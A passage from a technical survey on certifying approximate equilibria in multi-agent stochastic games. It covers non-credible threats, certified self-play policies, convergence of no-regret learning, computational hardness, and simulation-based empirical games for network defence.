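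The punishments also require every car to observe the others' actions, but at the junction, a car's position does not reveal its action. A car that tries to move stays in place 5% of the time, and the others cannot distinguish this from a decision to stay. If they punished every unexpected standstill, they would wrongly punish a car in about 40% of runs with ten attempted moves. If they ignored standstills, a car could delay the others without being punished.

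*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) studies agents that observe only their own actions and rewards and receive single-bit feedback. The aim is again an ε-equilibrium with the highest possible welfare, but the policies depend only on the current state, so they cannot include threats that react to past behaviour.

When two or more cars punish a deviator, the zero-sum game treats them as a single player. Their best punishment may be a random choice among joint actions, such as both pulling forward or both staying back. Separate cars can carry this out only if they share a source of random numbers that the deviator cannot predict.

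### Threats that nobody would carry out

In the punishment game, the coalition minimises the deviator's chance of success and ignores its own members' goals. It may therefore threaten actions that would also hurt the punishers, such as a collision, which makes the deviator's specification fail.

Suppose that car A only has to cross without a collision, while car B has to cross before A without a collision. Under the candidate joint policy, A goes first, so A succeeds and B fails. If B moves out of turn, the policy has A drive into it. Given this threat, B gains nothing by deviating, and the joint policy is an exact Nash equilibrium. But if B went ahead anyway, A would fail by carrying out the threat and could still succeed by letting B pass, so the threat won't deter B's owner if they expect A to give way.

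Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring a *subgame-perfect* equilibrium. Yan and colleagues define this as a joint policy that remains an equilibrium after every history, including those in which an agent has deviated. Permanent defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma meets this standard, because each agent's best reply is to defect if the other will defect forever. The punishments in HighNashSearch need not be subgame-perfect.

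Software can commit to a threat more firmly than a human driver can, and a car with A's policy would carry out the threat by driving into B. But the argument for specifying an equilibrium was that owners have no reason to alter their software, and that argument is weak here. The punishment code never runs while everyone complies, so A's owner can delete it without changing A's payoff, and may well want to, because the code makes the car drive into another car. The ε-Nash condition permits this deletion. After it, B gains by going first, but the condition does not cover two such changes in succession.

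NVI computes an equilibrium for every state and step, so its policies are subgame-perfect in the estimated model and cannot rely on non-credible threats. HighNashSearch's policies may rely on them. Its higher welfare on φ² (0.55 against 0.04) could come from these threats, from NVI's greedy choice of equilibria, or from both, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

### Equilibria when the model is known

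A designer who knows all the transition probabilities does not need sampling. PRISM-games, a software tool for verifying such models, takes a complete description of a game and computes a subgame-perfect equilibrium with high welfare. For games of fixed length, it works backwards and chooses the best equilibrium at each step, so it shares the weakness of NVI's greedy choice. Yan and colleagues instead unfold the whole game from a given starting state and optimise total welfare over all subgame-perfect equilibria. This becomes too slow as games grow, so they also give an approximate method that improves an equilibrium step by step. They applied it to automated parking and aircraft collision avoidance, with agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks. However, the policies may use the full state of the game, including parts that an agent would not perceive.

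When the model is known, the result has no failure probability, but it holds for the game as described and may fail in a slightly different one. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, replace each exact transition probability with an interval, such as a confidence interval from data. They look for joint policies that are ε-equilibria for every set of probabilities within the intervals. For each candidate, they compute the most each player could gain by deviating, under the probabilities that most favour the deviation, and keep the candidate only if no player's gain exceeds ε.

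This would be a natural way to certify a joint policy from samples, since the width of the intervals would reflect the data collected. However, a robust equilibrium may not exist, even if every game within the intervals has an equilibrium. The method for general-sum games handles only two players and requires a lower bound above zero for every possible transition, which 1,000 samples cannot provide for the rare outcomes at the junction.

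More recent work on larger classes of goals no longer certifies stability. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, also give each agent a logical specification and assume unknown transition probabilities, but they train the policies with standard multi-agent learning algorithms and never build a model of the game. They then run the finished joint policy afresh to compute confidence intervals for each agent's chance of success. In effect they certify $J_i(\pi)$, which HighNashSearch does not. To estimate the deviation gains, they search for better responses with a limited budget, which again gives only a lower bound on ε. If the search finds a gain above the tolerance, their procedure trains the agents once more, repeats the search, and then returns the joint policy whatever the result.

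## Self-play with a proof, and the policy the proof covers

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, an algorithm can find an ε-Nash equilibrium by playing complete episodes against itself. Unlike HighNashSearch, it doesn't need a simulator that can return to chosen states. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) proves this for an algorithm called optimistic Nash Q-learning. The theorem covers a mixture of policies from the whole training run, so it gives no guarantee to a developer who keeps only the final ones.

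### Upper and lower estimates of the value

At each of the $H$ steps of an episode, the max-player receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the min-player loses the same amount. For each step, state and pair of actions, the algorithm keeps an upper estimate $\overline{Q}$ and a lower estimate $\underline{Q}$ of the max-player's total reward from that point on, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. The upper estimates start at $H$, the largest total reward possible in an episode, and the lower ones start at 0.

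When a pair of actions occurs in a state for the $t$-th time, the algorithm observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ and updates both estimates:

$$\overline{Q} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\overline{Q} + \alpha_t\big(r + \overline{V}(s') + \beta_t\big),$$
$$\underline{Q} \leftarrow (1-\alpha_t)\,\underline{Q} + \alpha_t\big(r + \underline{V}(s') - \beta_t\big).$$

Here $\overline{V}(s')$ and $\underline{V}(s')$ are the current estimates for the next state. The step size is $\alpha_t = (H+1)/(H+t)$, so the first observation replaces the initial estimate and later ones are given smaller steps. The bonus $\beta_t = c\sqrt{H^3\iota/t}$, where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor, accounts for sampling error and shrinks as observations accumulate.

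The algorithm then computes new policies for the state just visited. The max-player uses $\overline{Q}$ as its payoffs and the min-player uses $\underline{Q}$, so both tend to try actions whose value is still uncertain. Because the two tables differ, the resulting one-step game is not zero-sum, and finding a Nash equilibrium of it could be very slow. The algorithm instead uses linear programming to find a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over pairs of actions from which neither player can gain by committing to a fixed action before the draw. The players draw their actions jointly from this distribution, and the averages of $\overline{Q}$ and $\underline{Q}$ under it become the state's new $\overline{V}$ and $\underline{V}$. Once the two tables agree, the one-step game is zero-sum, and each player's marginal distribution is a Nash equilibrium policy.

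With probability at least $1-p$, the true equilibrium value lies between the two estimates in every state throughout training. At the starting state, the gap between them, averaged over $K$ episodes, is at most a constant times $\sqrt{H^5SAB\iota/K}$. Bringing it down to ε therefore takes a number of episodes of the order of

$$\frac{H^5SAB\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \iota = \ln\frac{SABT}{p},$$

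where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ and $B$ are the players' numbers of actions, and $T$ is the total number of steps played. For 200 states, ten steps, four actions each and an ε of 0.1 (1% of the largest possible total), this is 32 billion episodes, before the logarithmic factor and an unspecified constant.

Bai and colleagues also present Nash V-learning, which keeps estimates only for states and needs about $H^6S(A+B)\iota/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This bound replaces $AB$ with $A+B$ but adds a factor of $H$, so it is lower only when both players have many actions relative to the episode length. Every algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^3S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 160 million in the example.

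### Why a known value does not give a good policy

When the gap between the estimates is narrow, a designer can tell what equilibrium play is worth. But the policies of any particular episode may not be close to an equilibrium, because the estimates for one step depend on policies for later steps that have since changed.

Take a two-step game in which some pair of actions has occurred three times at the first step. With $H = 2$ the step sizes are 1, 3/4 and 3/5, so the upper estimate, leaving out the bonus, is

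$$\overline{Q} = r + 0.1\,\overline{V}^{(1)} + 0.3\,\overline{V}^{(2)} + 0.6\,\overline{V}^{(3)},$$

where $\overline{V}^{(i)}$ is the second-step estimate that the algorithm used on the $i$-th occasion. Each of these estimates belongs to the second-step policies of its own episode. The sum therefore describes a mixture of three old continuations, whereas the current policies continue with whatever the second-step policies are now.

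A mixture of policies can be much harder to exploit than any policy in it. Suppose a player's probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors cycle through (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). The mean of the three policies is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which no opponent can beat on average. But the latest policy plays rock 90% of the time, so an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of $0.9 - 0.05 = 0.85$ a round.

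### The certified policy

Bai and colleagues recover a policy that their estimates do cover, which they call the *certified policy*. The max-player's version works as follows.

1. Draw one of the $K$ training episodes uniformly at random, and act at the first step as the policy of that episode prescribes.
2. After seeing the opponent's action, look up the earlier episodes in which the same state and pair of actions occurred at this step.
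3. Draw one of those episodes, using the weights from the update rule, and follow its policy at the next step.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the game ends.

In the two-step example, if the pair of actions had occurred in episodes 4, 9 and 15, the player would continue with the policy from episode 4 with probability 0.1, from episode 9 with probability 0.3 and from episode 15 with probability 0.6. These are the same weights as in $\overline{Q}$, so the estimate and the policy describe the same mixture.

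The proof works backwards from the last step, where the estimates bound the rewards directly. Suppose that at step $h+1$, the upper estimate from each old episode is at least what the max-player could earn against the min-player's certified continuation from that episode. The weighted average of these estimates is then at least what the max-player could earn against the mixture, because an opponent who faces a mixture can do no better than one who knows which policy the player has drawn. The same argument applies to the lower estimates. Writing $\hat\pi$ for the pair of certified policies, this gives

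$$g_1(\hat\pi) + g_2(\hat\pi) \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\overline{V}^k - \underline{V}^k\big)(s_1),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $k$ numbers the episodes. The theorem defines ε by the sum of the two deviation gains, so neither player can gain more than ε.

The algorithm already computes the right-hand side, so a designer can get a certificate from the actual run, and it may be much better than the worst-case formula suggests. This requires an explicit value for $c$ in the bonus, but the theorem only requires $c$ to be large enough, so somebody would have to work out a number from the proof.

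Drawing a new episode at every step matters because an opponent can otherwise infer which policy the player drew and exploit it. Suppose an episode is ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the player draws one of the three cycling policies at the start and keeps it throughout. An opponent who sees rock in the first round can infer with 90% confidence that the player drew the rock-heavy policy. Playing paper in the second round then wins 0.72 on average, even though the three policies still average to uniform play.

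To execute the mixture that the guarantee covers, a player must store the policies of all $K$ episodes. In the earlier example, each episode changes the policy in at most ten places, but storing four probabilities per change for 32 billion episodes still takes about five terabytes per player.

The mixture is also harder to test than an ordinary policy. The certified policy depends on the history, so finding a best response to it is not the standard single-agent problem. Bai and colleagues prove that learning a best response to an arbitrary history-dependent opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers use because they believe no fast algorithm exists. Their result is for the worst case and an unknown opponent, so it does not show that certified policies are hard to attack. It is still a reason to rely on the proof and give little weight to a failed search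 for deviations.

### Average and last-iterate convergence

The difference between a good average and a bad latest policy also appears in one-shot games, where it is easier to analyse. Suppose two players play a zero-sum game for $T$ rounds and adjust their policies as they go. Let $R_1$ be the extra amount that player 1 could have earned in total with the best single policy in hindsight, and define $R_2$ in the same way. The payoffs that the players actually received cancel, which leaves

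$$g_1(\bar\pi) + g_2(\bar\pi) = \frac{R_1 + R_2}{T},$$

where $\bar\pi$ contains each player's average policy. An algorithm is *no-regret* if its total regret $R_i$ grows more slowly than $T$. When both players use one, the average policies approach equilibrium. This says nothing about the policies of the last round, or *last iterate*.

The standard no-regret method is *multiplicative weights*. After each round, it multiplies the probability of every action by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is what the action would have earned and $\eta$ is a step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that in games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the method's policies move away from equilibrium, towards policies that give some actions almost no probability. The result also holds for decreasing step sizes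 and for a larger family of methods that includes gradient descent.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why, in the simple case where both players start from the same policy $x$. The three actions' payoffs against $x$ add up to zero, so the product of the three probabilities changes only through the rescaling, which divides it by $Z^3$ with

$$Z = \sum_i x_i e^{\eta u_i} \ge 1 + \eta\sum_i x_i u_i = 1.$$

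The last equality holds because a policy earns zero against itself. The product is largest for uniform play, and it falls in every round unless play is uniform. With $\eta = 1$, for example, one round turns (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) into about (0.49, 0.32, 0.19), and the product drops from 0.0313 to 0.0298. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) proves that in two-by-two games, gradient descent's regret per round goes to zero, so its average policies approach equilibrium, even though the policies themselves diverge from it.

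*Optimistic* multiplicative weights damps the cycling with a small change to the update. It counts the latest payoffs twice and subtracts the previous ones. *Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) shows that the method's last iterate converges in zero-sum games. But *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that this convergence can be arbitrarily slow in some games, even though the average comes within the order of $1/T$ of equilibrium after $T$ rounds.

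*Regularised* methods instead change the game, typically by adding to each player's payoff τ times the entropy of its policy, a measure of randomness. The last iterate can then converge quickly, but to an equilibrium of the modified game. Entropy lies between 0 and $\ln A$ for a player with $A$ actions, so a player at this equilibrium could gain at most $\tau\ln A$ in the original game by changing its policy, or 0.055 for three actions and a τ of 0.05. Zhang, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, object to this bias in methods that treat training language models on human preferences as a zero-sum game. They prove a convergence rate for the last iterate of optimistic multiplicative weights without regularisation. Rudolph and colleagues tested regularised methods with neural networks, for which no comparable bound on ε is available.

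Averaging whole-episode policies is not an easy alternative to the certified mixture either. Bai and colleagues show that in Markov games, a fast algorithm with no regret against arbitrary opponents would also solve the parity problem. Nash V-learning therefore runs a form of multiplicative weights separately in each state and extracts its own certified policy from the results.

### Replacing the mixture with one network

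Storing billions of policies is impractical, so a developer may want a single neural network. The simplest choice is to keep the last policy, but the guarantee does not cover it, and in the rock-paper-scissors cycle it can lose up to 0.85 a round. The alternative is to train a new network to imitate the mixture.

A network that receives only the current state and step cannot reproduce the certified policy in general, because the policy also depends on earlier actions. A network that receives the full history could do so in principle, but its probabilities will be slightly off. Suppose that after every history, the probability it gives to any set of actions is within δ of the mixture's. The chance that it acts differently at some point in an episode is then at most $H\delta$, and an episode pays at most $H$, so the payoff it guarantees falls by at most

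$$H^2\delta.$$

For ten steps, keeping this loss below 0.1 requires a δ of 0.001. The bound also assumes this accuracy after every history an opponent can bring about, whereas training error is averaged over the histories in the training data.

### Copying equilibrium play from recorded games

The same problem arises when a designer has a record of good play but no access to the players who produced it. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) shows that copying can fail even with unlimited data from players who follow an exact Nash equilibrium in a zero-sum Markov game.

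The example has three states. In the first, player 2 alone decides which state comes next. One choice leads to a state with zero payoff, the other to a version of matching pennies that favours player 1. In equilibrium player 2 always avoids matching pennies, so the data contain no examples of how player 1 would play it. A learner that copies player 1 has to guess. If it guesses badly, player 2 can gain by entering matching pennies, even though this would be irrational against a real equilibrium player, who would punish it.

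Freihaut and colleagues measure the risk with a coverage coefficient, $C_{\max}$. For each state and step, they divide the probability that a deviating player reaches the state, while the other follows the equilibrium, by the state's frequency in the data. $C_{\max}$ is the largest such ratio over all states, steps and deviations that are best responses to some policy, however bad. If one of these deviations reaches a state half of the time but the data contain that state once in 10,000 episodes, $C_{\max}$ is at least 5,000.

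They prove that any method restricted to recorded data needs at least the order of

$$\frac{C_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in the worst case, or 500,000 in this example for an ε of 0.1, up to a constant. Plain copying, known as *behaviour cloning*, needs at most the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, with further factors for the size of the game. In the three-state game $C_{\max}$ is infinite, and for any learning method some version of the game leaves the two deviation gains adding up to at least $(H-1)/60$, however many episodes the method sees. It does not help that the data cover every state that a best response to the true equilibrium would visit.

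The failure disappears if the learner can choose the states in which it queries the expert. Freihaut and colleagues give an algorithm, MAIL-WARM, that first learns how to reach each state and then queries the expert along the way. The number of queries grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and does not depend on $C_{\max}$. A developer who has stored a certified mixture can query it this way, even after histories that only a hostile opponent would produce, but a developer who has only records of past games cannot.

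### Computational hardness beyond zero-sum games

None of these algorithms finds Nash equilibria in general-sum games. The evidence that no fast method can do so in every such game involves PPAD, a class of problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In a typical problem, we are given the start of one path in a network of one-way paths and must find the end of any path or another start. Such a point must exist, but a short program can describe a network with $2^n$ nodes, so following the path may take exponentially long.

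Finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in PPAD, even with two players. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm finds ε-equilibria in time polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε.

A designer who accepts a fixed ε has a somewhat easier problem. Suppose each player has $N$ actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If each player samples actions from its equilibrium policy and then mixes equally among the samples, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that about $\ln N/\varepsilon^2$ samples keep all payoffs nearly unchanged. An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta therefore searches only policies that mix this many actions, in time $N^{O(\ln N/\varepsilon^2)}$. For 100 actions and an ε of 0.1, that is about $10^{921}$ steps, even if the constant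 in the exponent is only 1.

*Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) proves that for some constant ε, no algorithm is substantially faster, assuming the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, which is the assumption that path-following problems take nearly exponential time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extends the near-matching lower bound to an ε that shrinks as the game grows. Golowich generated the results with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

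Known fast algorithms can only guarantee an ε much larger than a designer would accept. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, cite a best reported guarantee of about 0.31 for two players with payoffs between 0 and 1. They also prove, under the same hypothesis, that for every fixed ε below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an ε-Nash equilibrium. These are all worst-case results, and particular games can be much easier, as the intersection was.

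The hypotheses remain unproved, and this area is changing quickly. Deng and colleagues mention preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude that claim to refute the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, but the claimed speed-up is too small to contradict the version for PPAD. Golowich also relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, roughly that the problems stay hard even if a solution may violate a small fraction of the constraints. OpenAI has announced a proof of this conjecture, though *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) still treats it as a hypothesis.

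### What a coarse correlated equilibrium gives up

Because of this hardness, researchers often aim for a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, the condition that Nash Q-learning uses inside each step. In a one-shot game with any number of agents, linear programming finds such an equilibrium efficiently from the payoff table, and no-regret learners reach one approximately without central control.

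In Markov games, the result depends on whether the policies may use a clock or memory. A *stationary* policy, such as a neural network with neither, applies the same rule whenever it reaches a given state. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard for a constant ε, even with two players who take turns. When only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous actions to coordinate, so coarse correlated equilibrium is as demanding as Nash equilibrium. This explanation doesn't apply when one player controls all the transitions, but *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains hard in that case too.

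If the rule may also depend on the step number, working backwards from the last step finds a coarse correlated equilibrium in a known game. For unknown games, Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm whose sample requirement grows only linearly with the number of agents, provided the agents share a source of random numbers. V-learning also works, but Farina and colleagues point out that the policies it produces generally depend on the history.

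An owner may have a reason to rewrite an agent's software even in an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. One example is a symmetric game with these payoffs for the row agent.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **C** | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A shared signal is either A or B, each with probability one half, and both agents are meant to play the action it gives. Following it earns 1. An agent that ignores the signal earns 0.5 by always playing A or always playing B, and 0.65 by always playing C, so this is an exact coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet C is better than A whatever the other agent does. An owner can therefore program an agent to play C when the signal is A and follow the signal otherwise. This gains 0.2 half of the time, or 0.1 on average. The equilibrium condition allows this gain because it covers only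 deviations that ignore the signal.

The agents also depend on the signal at run time. If it fails and each draws A or B independently, each earns 0.5 and could gain 0.15 by switching to C. In a zero-sum game, the agents could draw independently and still be in equilibrium.

A *correlated equilibrium* is stricter, because no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation after seeing it. This rules out the signal above. Linear programming can also find correlated equilibria in one-shot games, but a designer has to ask for them explicitly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that no-regret self-play in general reaches only the coarse kind, though people often credit it with reaching correlated equilibria.

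## Network defence games whose payoffs are estimated by simulation

When the attacker and the defender of a computer network both use learned policies, their game has far too many states for the methods above to visit. A designer can still run an attacker's policy against a defender's in a simulator and record each side's payoff. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) looks for approximate equilibria of such games with as few simulator runs as possible. Its error bounds depend on the number of policies, not on the number of states, so a policy can be a large neural network, but the bounds cover only policies that have been explicitly listed.

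### Empirical games and policy-space response oracles

Each side has a finite pool of policies. The designer estimates the payoffs for every attacker-defender pair by averaging over simulator runs, and enters them in a table with one row per defender policy and one column per attacker policy. This table is called an *empirical game*. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to studies of auctions and supply chains around 2000. A player using a mixed strategy in this game draws one policy at random and follows it for the whole run.

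*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a procedure that extends the pools by repeating three steps.

1. Estimate the payoffs of all new pairs.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the table.
3. For each player, train a new policy as a best response to the other player's equilibrium mixture, and add it to the pool.

The loop stops when neither new policy earns more than the current mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, if both pools start with rock alone, paper joins them as the best response to rock. The equilibrium of the new table is paper against paper, so scissors joins next as the best response to paper. With all three actions in the table, the equilibrium is uniform play and no response earns more, so the loop stops.

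The table in this example grows from one policy pair to four and then nine. Going from $k$ to $k+1$ policies per player adds $2k+1$ pairs, each needing many simulator runs. Lanier and colleagues report that solving the table takes milliseconds and that training a best response takes a bounded amount of computation, so simulation becomes the bottleneck.

A table also omits the order of events, so it can't show whether a policy relies on threats the player would not carry out. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a variant that stores the empirical game as a tree, which lets the solver apply stricter equilibrium concepts.

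### From payoff errors to deviation gains

Let $D_{ij}$ be the defender's true expected payoff when defender policy $i$ meets attacker policy $j$, and $\hat D_{ij}$ its estimate. Let τ be the largest error in any estimated payoff of either player. Suppose the defender's mixture $p$ and the attacker's mixture $q$ form an exact equilibrium of the estimated table. In the true table, the payoff of any defender policy $i$ against $q$ then satisfies

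$$(Dq)_i \;\le\; (\hat Dq)_i + \tau \;\le\; p^\top\hat Dq + \tau \;\le\; p^\top Dq + 2\tau.$$

This is the argument from the earlier example with ten policies per agent, using the equilibrium condition as the middle step. The same argument applies to the attacker, so the pair of mixtures is a 2τ-equilibrium of the true table. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018) prove this for any number of players in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*.

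The price is high even for moderate pools. With 50 policies per player there are 2,500 pairs and 5,000 payoffs to estimate. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the designer wants a τ of 0.01 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound require

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2\times 5000/0.05)}{2\times 0.01^2} \approx 61{,}000$$

runs per pair, or about 153 million in total. At one second per run, this would take one machine almost five years, for an ε of 0.02.

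Existing records usually support much weaker claims. Tuyls and colleagues applied the bound to matches among three versions of the Go program AlphaGo, with 63 to 133 games per pair. They could conclude that always using the strongest version is a 0.3-equilibrium with probability at least 0.78. Payoffs are win probabilities, so this guarantee still allows a gain of up to 30 percentage points from switching to another version.

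### The best of many noisy deviations

The bound requires every payoff in the table to be accurate at once. Accuracy on average is not enough, because the solver picks policies with high estimated payoffs, and some of those estimates are high by chance.

Suppose the attacker has one policy and the defender has ten, nine worth 0.50 and one worth 0.53. Each estimate is off by +0.02 or −0.02 with equal probability. At least one of the nine poorer policies will almost certainly appear to be worth 0.52. About half of the time, the best policy appears to be worth only 0.51, so the solver chooses a poorer one. The estimated deviation gain is then zero, because the solver chose the policy with the highest estimate, but the true gain is 0.03. The table also overstates the defender's payoff, at 0.52 instead of 0.50. The true gain is within the 2τ bound, which is 0.04 here.

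The bias goes the other way when a designer tests a given joint policy by looking for the best deviation. Suppose ten alternatives are worth as much as complying, and their estimates have the same errors of ±0.02. With probability 1023/1024, the best of them appears to gain 0.02. With normally distributed errors, the bias keeps growing as the designer tests more alternatives. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the best apparent gain averages 0.031 for ten such alternatives and 0.050 for a hundred.

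An apparent gain is therefore no evidence of a real one if the designer used the same runs to choose the deviation and to measure it. The designer can avoid this selection bias by simulating the chosen deviation again and estimating its gain from the new runs alone. A single comparison also needs a much smaller correction than 5,000 payoff estimates do.

### Progressive sampling

A payoff table needs fewer simulation runs if each payoff is sampled only until its estimate is good enough. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) compares two algorithms. Global sampling uses the same number of runs for every pair, as in the calculation above, while progressive sampling with pruning drops entries between rounds. *Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (2022) describes the general scheme for pruning. In each round, the algorithm samples every payoff still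 on its list, then removes those it has estimated well enough for its purpose. It stops when the list is empty or the sampling schedule runs out.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a payoff. Inequalities that also use its variance require fewer runs when the payoff varies little between runs. In the example above, a payoff with a known standard deviation of 0.05 needs about 1,400 runs with Bernstein's inequality instead of 61,000. In practice the algorithm must also estimate the variance, which requires additional runs.

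If the algorithm finishes, its guarantee applies uniformly to any equilibrium later computed from the table, so the designer can choose among several. But the algorithm provides no guarantee until it has sampled all the surviving payoffs accurately. Lanier and colleagues point out that one published schedule starts with 294 runs per pair, while the budgets they consider allow four runs for only a small fraction of the pairs.

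### Errors that do not matter

Many payoffs in a table have no bearing on whether a particular joint policy is an equilibrium. Lanier and colleagues keep track of which errors the 2τ argument actually uses. For an exact equilibrium of the estimated table, the defender's true deviation gain is at most

$$\max_i \sum_j q_j\,(D_{ij}-\hat D_{ij}) \;+\; \sum_{i,j} p_i q_j\,(\hat D_{ij}-D_{ij}).$$

The first term is the amount by which the estimates may understate the payoff from a deviation, and the second is the amount by which they may overstate the defender's payoff from complying. Errors in the opposite directions cannot hide a gain from deviating. Each error is multiplied by the attacker's probability $q_j$, so the defender's estimated payoffs against an attacker policy that never occurs can be arbitrarily wrong without affecting either term. If the solver finds only an approximate equilibrium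 of the estimated table, we must also add the gain from deviating that remains in that table.

Suppose the attacker plays three policies with probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the defender's estimates against them are off by at most 0.01, 0.05 and 0.40. The 2τ bound is 0.80. The weighted version is at most

$$2\times(0.9\times 0.01 + 0.1\times 0.05) = 0.028.$$

To bound both players' gains, a designer therefore needs accurate payoffs only for pairs in which at least one policy is in use. If the defender mixes $s_D$ of its $n_D$ policies and the attacker $s_A$ of its $n_A$, the number of such pairs is

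$$n_D s_A + n_A s_D - s_D s_A.$$

If each player has 50 policies and uses five of them at equilibrium, 475 of the 2,500 policy pairs include at least one policy in use. Simulating only those pairs, at 61,000 runs each, takes 29 million runs instead of 153 million. This reduction nearly disappears when the equilibrium uses most of the policies.

The designer doesn't know in advance which policies the equilibrium will use. Lanier and colleagues give a simple loop that solves the table, simulates any relevant pairs that are still missing, and repeats until none are missing. With 50 policies per player, the loop ends after at most 100 rounds. If every simulated pair gets the same fixed number of runs, a union bound over all 5,000 payoffs remains valid regardless of how the loop selects pairs.

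### A certificate from simulated payoffs

The weighted bound contains the true payoffs, so nobody can evaluate it in a real application. Lanier and colleagues derive a certificate that needs only simulated ones. It assumes that every deviation nobody has simulated yet earns the maximum payoff. Let $D^{\text{opt}}$ be the defender's table with the maximum in all unsimulated entries, and let ζ be a margin that covers the sampling error of all simulated payoffs with a chosen probability. The defender's deviation gain is then at most

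$$\max_i\,(D^{\text{opt}}q)_i - p^\top\hat Dq + 2\zeta,$$

provided that somebody has simulated all pairs in which both policies are in use. The attacker's bound has the same form, and the certificate is the larger of the two.

For example, suppose the attacker plays two policies with probability one half each, and the defender's mixture earns 0.5. Another defender policy earns 0.4 against the first, but nobody has simulated it against the second. The certificate assigns it

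$$0.5\times 0.4 + 0.5\times 1 = 0.7,$$

a possible gain of 0.2 before the margin. If a simulation then gives 0.5 for the missing pair, the policy is worth only 0.45 and the possible gain disappears.

Lanier and colleagues computed the certificate for three synthetic games with payoffs between 0 and 1, using four runs per simulated pair. It held in all 48 trials but was too loose to be useful. The average certificates were 0.94, 0.94 and 0.52, against average true exploitabilities of 0.017, 0.038 and 0.062. The margin $2\zeta$ alone contributed 0.48. For the games that require 80 pairs, Lanier and colleagues calculate that a certificate of 0.10 would take 101 runs per pair, or 8,080 in total, and one of 0.05 would take 32,640 in total. Simulating the complete table at four runs per pair takes 1,764. The selective approach needs fewer runs than the complete table for the same precision, but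 high precision still takes many runs.

No single new bound is both four to six times tighter than the 2τ bound and computable without the true payoffs, although the paper's conclusion describes the new bounds as having both properties. The weighted bound averaged a quarter of 2τ in the paper's tests, but it requires the true payoff table. The certificate that can be computed without that table came out at 0.94.

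They also claim that ζ stays valid even if the results determine when sampling stops. However, their printed formula gives a margin that is slightly too small for an unlimited number of runs. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an average of normally distributed payoffs will eventually stray outside such a margin if sampling never ends. Fixing the number of runs per pair in advance avoids the problem.

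### Choosing which pairs to simulate

Their algorithm, Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling (RWPS), simulates a few pairs and predicts the payoffs of the rest. It works as follows.

1. Train three small neural networks on all payoffs simulated so far, including those from earlier rounds of PSRO. Their average prediction fills the missing entries, and their disagreement $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ measures uncertainty.
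2. Draw 32 random versions of the table from these predictions, each with 80% of the policies, and solve them all. Average the probabilities with which the solutions use each policy, then mix these averages with a uniform distribution to get $\tilde p_i$ and $\tilde q_j$.
3. Give each unsimulated pair the score $\tilde p_i\,\tilde q_j\,\hat\sigma_{ij}$, which is high if the equilibrium is likely to use both policies and the payoff is uncertain.
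4. Simulate the pair with the highest score or, with probability 0.15, a random pair.

The random choices guard against attackers that the networks cannot distinguish. The networks receive only a short description of each policy, such as its average actions in 32 test situations, and two attackers may behave identically in those situations but very differently elsewhere. Lanier and colleagues prove that a deterministic rule based on such descriptions and past payoffs can miss the dangerous attacker at any budget that doesn't cover the full table.

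### Results on synthetic games

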